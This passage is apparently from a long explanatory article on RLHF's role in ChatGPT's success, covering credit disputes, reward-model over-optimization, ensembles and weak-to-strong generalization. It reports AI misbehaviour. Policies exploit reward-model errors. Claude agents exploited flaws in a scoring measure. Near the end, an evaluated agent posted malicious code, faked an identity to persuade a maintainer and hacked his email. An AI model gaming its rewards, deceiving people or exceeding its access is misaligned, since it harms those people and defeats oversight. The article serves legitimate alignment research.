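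This is because a model has difficulty fitting human-written text exactly, even when the text is very good. OpenAI had described a related problem in its launch post. The best answer depends on what the model has learned, but a human-written example reflects what its writer knows. For example, a trainer who knows when a small town was founded might include the date in an example answer. If the model hasn't learned the date, the example trains it to give a confident date anyway.

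Rankings partly avoid this, because people choose among replies that the model can write, and a reply that admits ignorance can rank first. But OpenAI noted that reinforcement learning had no "source of truth". If the trainer doesn't check the facts, a reply that confidently gives a wrong date may rank first, and the reward model will learn to prefer replies like it.

Early versions of ChatGPT claimed to have sent an email or called an Uber. Schulman recalled that about 30 examples of the assistant explaining that it couldn't do such things were enough to fix this, and that the model generalised to abilities the examples didn't mention. This supports Christiano's belief in supervised examples, at least for behaviour that is easy to demonstrate.

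Liam Fedus, another of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that the team had added conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit", and that the conversational data had a big positive effect. That data went into both the supervised examples and the rankings, so its effect isn't evidence for or against RLHF.

In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023), Altman said that what mattered was usability, "both the RLHF and the interface to it", and not the underlying model. Leike told Heaven that the team didn't understand why ChatGPT had spread so fast.

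### Why the share is hard to state

Lambert writes in Interconnects' *An unexpected RL renaissance* that RLHF was "necessary, but not sufficient for ChatGPT". If he is right, no single percentage describes RLHF's share of the credit. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each can claim the whole company as a consequence of their decision, so the two claims add up to twice its value. Credit for ChatGPT could overlap in the same way between RLHF and the free chat window.

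Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. He had estimated that this impact was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, which Christiano at first called unreasonable. But Habryka meant all investment in AI, by any company, which he guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Ten billion is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano said he could probably agree with the estimate.

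Christiano and Habryka still differed on how much sooner ChatGPT's release would bring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks and Habryka 8 to 16 weeks. These estimates cover the whole release, so RLHF's part in it remained in dispute.

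## Whether several weak models make a good teacher: experiments since 2022

The 2017 experiments did not settle whether three reward predictors taught better than one. Other researchers have since tested groups of weak models directly, either by having several reward models score one policy or by having weak models label the examples used to train a stronger model. Groups usually did better than single models in both kinds of test, but how much better depended on whether their members made different mistakes.

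### A large reward model in place of people

Stiennon and colleagues had shown over-optimization in summaries, but measuring it precisely takes far more human comparisons than most teams can afford. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, came out a month before ChatGPT and used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model picked the better answer in 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those choices, then used them one at a time to train policies. The gold model then scored the policies' answers.

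The gold score rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets how fast the score rises, and β sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals β times *d*. The policy returns to its starting quality at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the starting model as the peak.

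Larger reward models had a lower β, while α hardly changed with size. If α is 1, the gold score peaks at 1.8 with a β of 0.4, at a KL divergence of 20. With a β of 0.3, it peaks at 3.1, at a divergence of 106. A slightly more robust reward model can therefore train a policy much further before its gold score starts to fall.

Best-of-N sampling followed a similar formula, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

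Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. They also calculated that if developers covered the same distance in *k* rounds, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each, the final score would rise by β*d* ln *k*. They did not test this, but it fits the earlier Atari results, where policies exploited reward models that had stopped learning.

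The gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. It always gives the same answer to the same comparison, and it comes from the same GPT-3 family as the models that learned from it, so they may share errors. It also can't show where labelers' choices differ from what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* still treats the study as its closest forerunner, but notes that the study found no explicit law for the number of comparisons.

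### Why averaging should help, and when it stops helping

Gao and colleagues gave a simple model of one part of the problem. A reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus some error. Training that favours high scores therefore favours lucky errors as well as good answers. If quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of each gain in score that is real is

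$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the variance of a reward model's errors equals the variance of true quality, half of the gain in its score is real. Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth and raises the real share to 83%. But if half of the error variance comes from mistakes that all five models make, averaging does not reduce that half. The real share is then only 62.5%, and even a thousand models could not raise it above 67%.

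This model explains why gains are smaller than the reward model predicts, but not why quality eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to policies producing answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Averaging reward models helps with this problem only if they score unfamiliar answers differently.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimization in language models. They compared three rules for turning several scores into one reward:

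- **Mean:** average the scores.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty penalty:** take the average and subtract λ times the variance, so that disagreement lowers the reward.

Suppose five reward models score two answers, and λ is 0.5:

| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
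| Answer B | 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

One model has badly overrated answer B. The mean still ranks B first, so a policy trained on the mean would learn to exploit that model's error. The other two rules rank A first.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main tests each reward model had 44 million. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. Five reward models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of their output layers and the order of their training data. In some runs the researchers mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to match roughly the rate at which human labelers disagree.

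With best-of-N sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher (70% in the abstract) when they were noisy. The worst-case rule and the uncertainty penalty showed no over-optimization, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement.

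Ensembles of four or five models did about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three, the number used in 2017. Ensembling also helped when each reward model had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so the benefit was not limited to very small models.

These results are the best support for the idea that a group of small models can train a larger one well. Five models of 44 million parameters have 220 million in total, less than a sixth of the policy's size. But the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The artificial label errors were also random, and averaging removes random errors best.

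### Models that share a pretrained base share errors

Reward models for language usually start as copies of one pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research tested the drawbacks of this shared origin. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times on human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size.

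The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of 16 outputs, where two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half of the time.

Models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same outputs. Reward models built on the same pretrained version scored each other's top-rated outputs higher than models built on different versions did. Gleave and Irving had suspected a problem like this when their tests of language ensembles gave disappointing results.

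Eisenstein and colleagues then compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five members. In one, the members had different pretraining, and in the other they shared it. The table shows how often a best-of-N summary beat one from the starting model, according to a larger T5 reward model:

| Who picked the summary | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining, averaged | 87.3% |
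| Five with different pretraining, averaged | 90% |

Combining models with different pretraining more than doubled the improvement, but it requires pretraining five models. The combination rules differed little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found the mean to be the riskiest rule. Their labels came from a gold model with added mistakes, whereas this study used labels from people.

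The worst-case rule also has a problem because the Bradley-Terry formula determines only the gaps between a model's scores. Suppose one model gives answers A and B scores of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 3. The lowest scores are 1 for A and 3 for B, so B wins, and the first model has no influence only because its scores are higher. Normalizing each model's scores overall, as in 2017, doesn't fix this, because the offset between two models can change from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

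Even the ensembles whose members had different pretraining failed in predictable ways after reinforcement learning. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data for an assistant contained lists, but roughly half of the policy's answers did after training against the ensemble. Summaries became twice as long and copied more from the post being summarised. When the researchers trained a policy for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case all five reward models gave high scores to the same habit, so combining them could not reveal the mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues noted that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty about examples far from the training data, which are the kind a heavily trained policy produces.

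Researchers have also tested ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three output layers. A policy trained against it reached gold scores similar to those from three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other methods, including small add-on layers for each member, averaging the weights of several models, and sending each prompt to specialised parts of one model. It reports that ensembles of add-on layers resisted exploitation better than ensembles of output layers. Most of these methods save computation by sharing a pretrained base, so they probably keep its errors.

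### Separate models for separate qualities

Reward models in a group can also each score something different. For its chatbot Sparrow, announced in September 2022, DeepMind trained preference models to predict which reply people would prefer and a rule model to estimate whether a reply broke a rule, such as one against making threats. Both kinds of model learned from human judgments, and DeepMind combined their scores into the reward used to train the chatbot.

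OpenAI added rule-based reward models to RLHF for GPT-4 in 2023. These were GPT-4 classifiers that checked a reply against a human-written rubric, for example to decide whether it refused a harmful request in the desired style. Because GPT-4 did the judging, this is not a case of a weaker model training a stronger one.

These systems let developers judge safety and usefulness separately, but they don't average out errors. If only one model checks for threats, no other model can catch a threat it misses.

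### Weak models as direct teachers

In all of these systems, reward models scored the policy's own outputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues instead trained a large model directly on a small model's labels. The small model stood in for human supervisors, and the aim was to see how far the large model could surpass it.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

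$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same large model trained on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 78% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 18 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, or 0.6. The measure is 0 if the student only matches its teacher and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. It doesn't show how large the gap was, so a student that scores 89% with a teacher at 88% and a ceiling of 90% recovers half the gap by gaining one point.

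A student can copy many of its teacher's mistakes and still outperform it. Suppose the teacher gets 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. A student that copies 21 of those mistakes, corrects the other 19 and keeps 59 of the teacher's 60 right answers scores 78. Burns and colleagues thought this was possible because the student, a larger model, had already learned much about the task in pretraining, so the weak labels only had to show it which task to do.

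They used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining computation differed by up to a factor of ten million:

| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and over 40% when teacher and student were close in size |
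| Predicting people's choices in ChatGPT's reward-model data | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task is the most relevant to ChatGPT because its comparisons come from the dataset on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models. If a weak model had supplied the comparisons instead of people, the resulting reward model would probably have been only slightly better than the weak one. Burns and colleagues measured the reward model's accuracy but did not train a policy against it, so the experiment doesn't show whether a policy could exploit it.

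They also tried three ways to recover more:

- **Confidence.** An extra term in the training loss encouraged the student to trust its own predictions when they conflicted with the labels. With the smallest teacher and largest student, the median recovery on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.
- **Intermediate models.** A small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still. This resembles amplification without the person who coordinates the copies. It helped in chess, but only a little on language tasks in early tests and not at all on reward modeling.
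- **More reading first.** Before training on weak labels, the student practised on the text of ChatGPT conversations, without the human choices. This added about 10 to 20 percentage points on reward modeling.

Training a student longer on a weak teacher's labels can make it worse. With unlimited data, the student would learn to imitate the teacher perfectly, errors included, and so perform no better than it does. Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones.

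Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy people's mistakes more readily than these students copied a small model's. The students had also probably seen similar questions with human answers in their pretraining text, whereas future models may have to show abilities that their pretraining text never demonstrated.

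### Improvements and objections since 2023

Anthropic used the same measure to test whether AI systems could do alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two of the company's researchers spent seven days on the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset, using a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. A team of agents running Anthropic's Claude models then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%.

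Anthropic also wrote that the agents had exploited flaws in the scoring in ways it had not expected, and warned about overfitting to the measure. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production". A method that recovers nearly the whole gap in one set-up may therefore not work in another.

Another approach is to discard bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes training a network on examples with known answers to predict which of the weak teacher's labels are reliable. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest predicted reliability.

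The objections mostly concern errors that more data won't remove. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its statistical framework, that a student trained on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer as the data grows. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the strong model is confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots, in pipelines that include RLHF. It suggests watching the strong model's variance for early signs of these errors.

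### Groups of weak teachers

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) replaced the single weak teacher with a group of up to five. It adapted AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s that trains simple classifiers one after another, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *EnsemW2S* does this for each token of an answer. All the models learn from the same correctly labelled examples, then label new questions together by adding up their weighted predictions for each token.

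Each model's vote depends on its error rate ε and on the error rate $\varepsilon_0$ of the original pretrained model:

$$\text{vote} = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon} + \ln\frac{\varepsilon_0}{1-\varepsilon_0}$$

If the original model gets 60% of tokens wrong, a model that gets 40% wrong has a vote of 0.81, and one that gets 50% wrong has a vote of 0.41. A model that does no better than the original gets no vote.

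The weak models had 3 billion parameters each and the student had 7 billion. The table gives accuracy on three sets of multiple-choice questions:

| | Science (ARC) | Cause and effect (Quartz) | Mathematics (Math-MC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One weak model | 54.0% | 81.3% | 61.7% |
| Weak group | 57.0% | 85.2% | 64.0% |
| Student taught by one weak model | 56.7% | 85.0% | 62.9% |
| Student taught by the group | 58.7% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
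| Ceiling | 59.4% | 88.8% | 65.9% |

With the single weak model as the baseline, the group of weak models raised the share of the performance gap recovered from 0.51 to 0.87 in science, from 0.49 to 0.91 on Quartz, and from 0.28 to 0.79 in mathematics. Accuracy rose by only two to three points.

The student also trained on the correct labels used to train the weak models. A comparison student, apparently trained only on those labels, scored 56.0%, 83.5% and 62.9%. One weak teacher therefore added at most 1.5 points to these scores, while the group added 2.1 to 4.6.

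Gains on harder questions and on a different mathematics test ranged from 1 to 3.9 points. The 3.9-point gain comes from the paper's table of results for hard mathematics questions, but the paper's text gives 1.17 points for the same comparison.

These teachers were weak only individually. Together, the five 3-billion-parameter models had 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as the student, and the group alone did at least as well as the student taught by a single weak model. Burns and colleagues had tested much larger differences between teacher and student. Agrawal and colleagues also left reward modeling, where Burns and colleagues had recovered the least, for future work.

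Results from other groups of teachers are mixed. A review by Agrawal and colleagues notes that combining ensembles with human oversight, tried in 2024, brought limited gains on yes-or-no language tasks. Another project used several specialised weak teachers instead of one generalist. A third had a panel of small models vote on another model's answers, and the panel was a better judge than a single large model.

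### Which weak teachers to combine

Adding teachers may help less when the student is large. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student is more likely to beat its teacher when it learns something close to the teacher's "posterior mean", which is roughly the average prediction of all the teachers that the same training could have produced. A large student can approach that average from a single teacher's labels, so it may get part of the benefit of several teachers from just one.

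The most accurate teachers are not always the best to combine either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students simple enough to analyse exactly. Such a student inherits only the kinds of error it can reproduce, so a teacher with large errors that the student can't reproduce can be more useful than a more accurate one.

In one of their examples, two teachers give fixed predictions, but there are two possible versions of the truth. The teachers' predictions and the unlabelled data look exactly the same in both. The student's average squared error works out as follows:

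| What the student learns from | If version 1 is true | If version 2 is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher 1 alone | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Teacher 2 alone | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Equal mix | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Five eighths teacher 1, three eighths teacher 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Three eighths teacher 1, five eighths teacher 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Correct labels | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In both versions, the equal mix has about half the error of the better teacher alone. Choosing the best mix requires some correct labels, because nothing else distinguishes the two versions. Li and Cai showed that the number of correct labels needed for this choice depends on the number of teachers, not on the size of the student's internal representation. Their proofs assume that the student's predictions depend linearly on the labels, which is not true when a language model is fine-tuned.

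## Which steps are cited, and who gets the credit

Histories of ChatGPT's training differ widely depending on who wrote them. Researchers cite papers, OpenAI has mostly cited its own projects, and journalists tend to name one technique and one person, Paul Christiano.

### The steps that people name

The InstructGPT paper's review of earlier work has the longest list of citations for the language-model period. Ouyang and colleagues cited the 2017 and 2018 papers for the original development of RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and four projects from 2019 to 2021 for its use in summarizing text. They wrote that the summarization work was influenced by nine other papers on human feedback as a reward, in areas such as dialogue, translation and story writing.

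News reports give much shorter accounts. In October 2026, the Canadian technology site BetaKit wrote that Christiano had helped introduce RLHF as an early researcher at OpenAI, and that the technique had fuelled major breakthroughs in generative AI. The article cited no papers and gave no dates.

| Account | Steps named before ChatGPT |
| --- | --- |
| The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues | Ten papers on learning from ratings and rankings, 2011 to 2016 |
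| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Robots and Atari games (2017 and 2018), four summary projects (2019 to 2021), and nine papers in neighbouring areas |
| OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, January 2022 | The 2017 paper, the 2020 summaries and the 2021 book summaries |
| OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT, November 2022 | InstructGPT, as the source of the method |
| Christiano's essay on the impact of RLHF, 2023 | A failed attempt with language models in 2017, the 2019 project and the 2020 summaries |
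| BetaKit, October 2026 | RLHF at OpenAI |

None of the six accounts starts with a group of simple models training a stronger one. The 2017 paper comes closest because it describes an ensemble, though only as a modification of the basic method.

The 2017 paper and the 2020 summarization project are named most often. The 2019 project with GPT-2 is easier to miss, and OpenAI did not cite it when announcing InstructGPT, although Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method followed the 2019 and 2020 projects.

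### Work from before 2017

Christiano et al. credited parts of their method to Wilson et al. and Daniel et al. Five years later, the InstructGPT paper's review of earlier work did not mention either group or TAMER.

Work two steps back probably goes uncited because researchers cite what they built on directly, and that work already cites its own predecessors. But readers who stop at the InstructGPT paper will think that RLHF began in 2017.

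Whether they would be wrong depends on how RLHF is defined. The year 2017 is a fair starting date if RLHF means training a deep neural network on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. But Akrour and colleagues had already described a broader version in 2011, in which people judge behaviour, a model learns to predict their judgments, and a policy improves against that model. Their experiments used very simple robots and a program in place of the human expert.

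### Summaries and dialogue outside OpenAI

Ouyang and colleagues cited six papers for RLHF and its use in summarizing. The only one with no author from OpenAI or DeepMind is a paper on summaries by Böhm and colleagues, published in 2019, the same year as OpenAI's GPT-2 project. OpenAI left that paper out of its InstructGPT announcement, so the announcement makes the work on summaries look like a single company's.

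The omission of dialogue research is stranger, since ChatGPT is a dialogue system. Ouyang and colleagues named three dialogue papers from 2019, one of them by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Ziegler and colleagues also took the KL penalty from Jaques's earlier work, and OpenAI used it again in its work on summaries and books and in InstructGPT.

These omissions bear on whether RLHF would have reached language models without OpenAI, as well as on fairness. Two groups outside the company were training language systems on human feedback in 2019, which suggests that the idea was already circulating among researchers, but doesn't show that either group would have built a product.

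### The DeepMind half of the 2017 paper

Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, three of the 2017 paper's six authors, worked at DeepMind. News reports on RLHF usually leave them out.

The lecture series that brought Christiano to Toronto in November 2026 is an odd example. On its page *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, the host, the AI Safety Foundation, credits Christiano with having "developed" RLHF at OpenAI and led a team that scaled it up for production. The same page lists Legg on the committee that nominates lecturers and gives only his job at Google DeepMind.

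Leike contributed more than his place on the author list suggests. He worked on the 2018 Atari follow-up and wrote DeepMind's proposal for recursive reward modeling. He then moved to OpenAI, and a note in the InstructGPT paper lists him and Ryan Lowe as the team leads.

### Where weaker models enter the story

Several sources do connect AI models that help train other models with ChatGPT or its method, but they make the link in different ways.

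In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues mention steering a language model with a second, usually smaller, one as a way to make its behaviour less harmful. The smaller model influences the larger one's output during generation but does not retrain it, so the larger model behaves as before once the smaller one is removed. This method let a weaker model guide a stronger one before ChatGPT, but it was an alternative to RLHF rather than a step towards it.

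In one of their weak-to-strong tasks, Burns and colleagues used the comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models, but with labels from a weak model instead of people. A reader who remembers only that the study involved weak teachers and ChatGPT's data could easily conclude that weak models had trained ChatGPT.

The third link is CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based model that OpenAI presented in June 2024. It critiques code written by ChatGPT to help the people who judge that code for RLHF. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Unveils CriticGPT*, human trainers inserted mistakes into ChatGPT's code and wrote feedback as if they had just found them, and CriticGPT learned to catch such errors. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, as it had trained ChatGPT. In tests, reviewers preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT over those by a person alone more than 60% of the time. These teams also invented fewer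 problems than CriticGPT did alone.

A preference rate of 60% is a modest gain, since 50% would mean no difference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two scores. The Decoder reported that people gave better assessments in 60% of cases, which sounds like a measure of accuracy, but according to Maginative, the figure measures which critique other reviewers liked more.

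McAleese and Trębacz's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, OpenAI's own post on the project, describes several limits. The model still invents errors, and trainers who see an invented error sometimes mislabel the code because of it. It looks for mistakes that a reviewer can point to in one place, but real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. On very complex tasks, even an expert with help may not be able to judge the answer.

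McAleese and Trębacz concluded that a version of GPT-4 trained in this way could help people give better feedback for training GPT-4. This loop, in which a model helps to train its successor, resembles amplification and recursive reward modeling, where AI systems help a person judge. But here there is only one helper, it is not weaker than the model it helps to train, and the person still decides.

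OpenAI had made the case for such helpers in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, in a post on model-written critiques of summaries. People struggle to spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay, so a model may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors they regularly miss. OpenAI wanted to train assistants to point out these flaws. It also found that larger models were better at criticising their own work, and that size improved critiques more than it improved summaries. If that holds generally, a developer choosing a helper would want one large model rather than several simple ones.

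Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, told *Wired* that CriticGPT "might be a stepping stone" towards more effective feedback in the long run, according to MIT News. CriticGPT arrived about a year and a half after ChatGPT, so it can't be part of ChatGPT's origins.

### How people describe Christiano's part

Descriptions of Christiano's role range from narrow to very broad. *Paul Christiano*, a profile by METR, an AI evaluation organisation he once advised, credits him with leading the research on the 2017 paper. When he became head of AI safety at the AI Safety Institute run by NIST, the US standards agency, NIST wrote that he "pioneered work on" RLHF. In Christiano and Wiblin, the host calls him "one of the inventors".

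The broadest claims credit RLHF to Christiano alone. Patel (2026), in the introduction to his interview *Paul Christiano*, wrote that Christiano had "invented RLHF" at OpenAI, though in the interview itself he introduced Christiano as someone who "helped invent" it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an article for Forbes Australia, called Christiano the researcher "behind" the technique.

Some texts repeat the wording of earlier ones. When Christiano joined its board in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that he had "contributed foundational work" on RLHF. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) used almost the same words. In October, BetaKit reported Geoffrey Hinton's opinion that RLHF had made the rollout of today's chatbots possible. In November, BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation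 board member says* (2026) stated this as fact.

"One of the inventors" seems about right for Christiano. The strongest argument for giving him a large share of the credit is that he is the only author on all five papers in the main sequence: the 2017 paper, the GPT-2 project, the summaries paper, the books paper and InstructGPT. He was also the one who pushed for language models, and his first prototype failed.

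Equally concrete arguments support giving Christiano a smaller share of the credit. He is one of nine primary authors among the 20 on the InstructGPT paper, and by the time it came out he had moved to his own nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. ChatGPT appeared almost two years after he left OpenAI. John Schulman led the work on ChatGPT and was lead author of the 2017 paper on PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used to train both InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

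### Christiano on his own contribution

In 2023, Christiano described his role in RLHF more modestly than most of the people who credit him. In their first interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel described RLHF as something Christiano had developed that millions of people now used, and asked how to find theoretical problems that would matter in practice. Christiano answered that RLHF was "very simple compared to many things". He called it a natural step that people probably should have taken and probably would have taken at some point anyway, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration".

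He contrasted it with his later research at the Alignment Research Center, which he thought was unusual or hard enough that it might never happen without his group, even if it was a good idea.

He also said that, in practice, developers build a very simple version, see what goes wrong, fix it, make the system larger and look again. That matches the record from 2017 to 2020 quite well, including the GPT-2 policies that copied whole sentences and the new instructions for labelers that followed.

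His answer calls for some caution. Earlier in 2023 he had defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI development, and if the technique was coming anyway, he deserves less blame as well as less credit. Still, the parallel work of 2019 supports his main point that other people would have tried it.

It is harder to say how soon they would have done it well. Habryka observed that few other labs had set up RLHF by the time of ChatGPT, which is evidence against a short delay. Even a two-year delay would have changed which company released the first widely used chatbot of this kind.

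### Hinton's remarks in 2026

Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and worked at Google until 2023. He co-founded the lecture series at which Christiano spoke, and he introduced Christiano to journalists in October 2026. According to BetaKit, Hinton said that RLHF had enabled the public rollout of today's chatbots and given OpenAI a huge advantage over Google.

The first half fits what OpenAI's staff have said about preference training, which taught ChatGPT to refuse requests and admit that it is an AI. It gives preference training more credit than Christiano did, since he thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

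Knowing about RLHF can't have given OpenAI an advantage over Google, because half of the 2017 paper's authors worked for Google's own DeepMind. DeepMind also announced its chatbot Sparrow two months before ChatGPT came out. If RLHF gave OpenAI an advantage, it came from having used the method in a product since InstructGPT and being willing to release a chatbot to everyone.

### Why Christiano expects it to break down

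In the October briefing, Christiano said that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". Several groups are working on alternatives, but he thought it was unclear which would succeed, or when. He put his own nonprofit's chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

This is the worry he had before the 2017 paper, that RLHF would fail once people could no longer judge a system's actions. OpenAI has described early signs of this. The Decoder quotes the company explaining in 2024 that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become more subtle, so trainers find them harder to spot and the comparisons harder to make. A reward model trained on those comparisons will miss the same mistakes.

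Field reports that Hinton made a related point at the lectures, saying that getting a system to produce answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". Field also attributes to both men the view that RLHF is a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". The exact words deserve some caution, since the article calls the 2026 lectures the first, while BetaKit calls them the third annual edition.

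Field's main example is an agent running Anthropic's Claude in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, and a code maintainer stood in its way. Christiano said it then set up a second identity, posing as an ordinary user, to persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

That behaviour probably comes more from training on task success than from training on people's comparisons of answers. In both cases, though, the policy learns to do whatever the scoring rewards. As Christiano and Wiblin summarise the lectures, current training produces models that seek high scores, and penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

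In Patel's summary of the November interview, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for known loopholes to work for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control.
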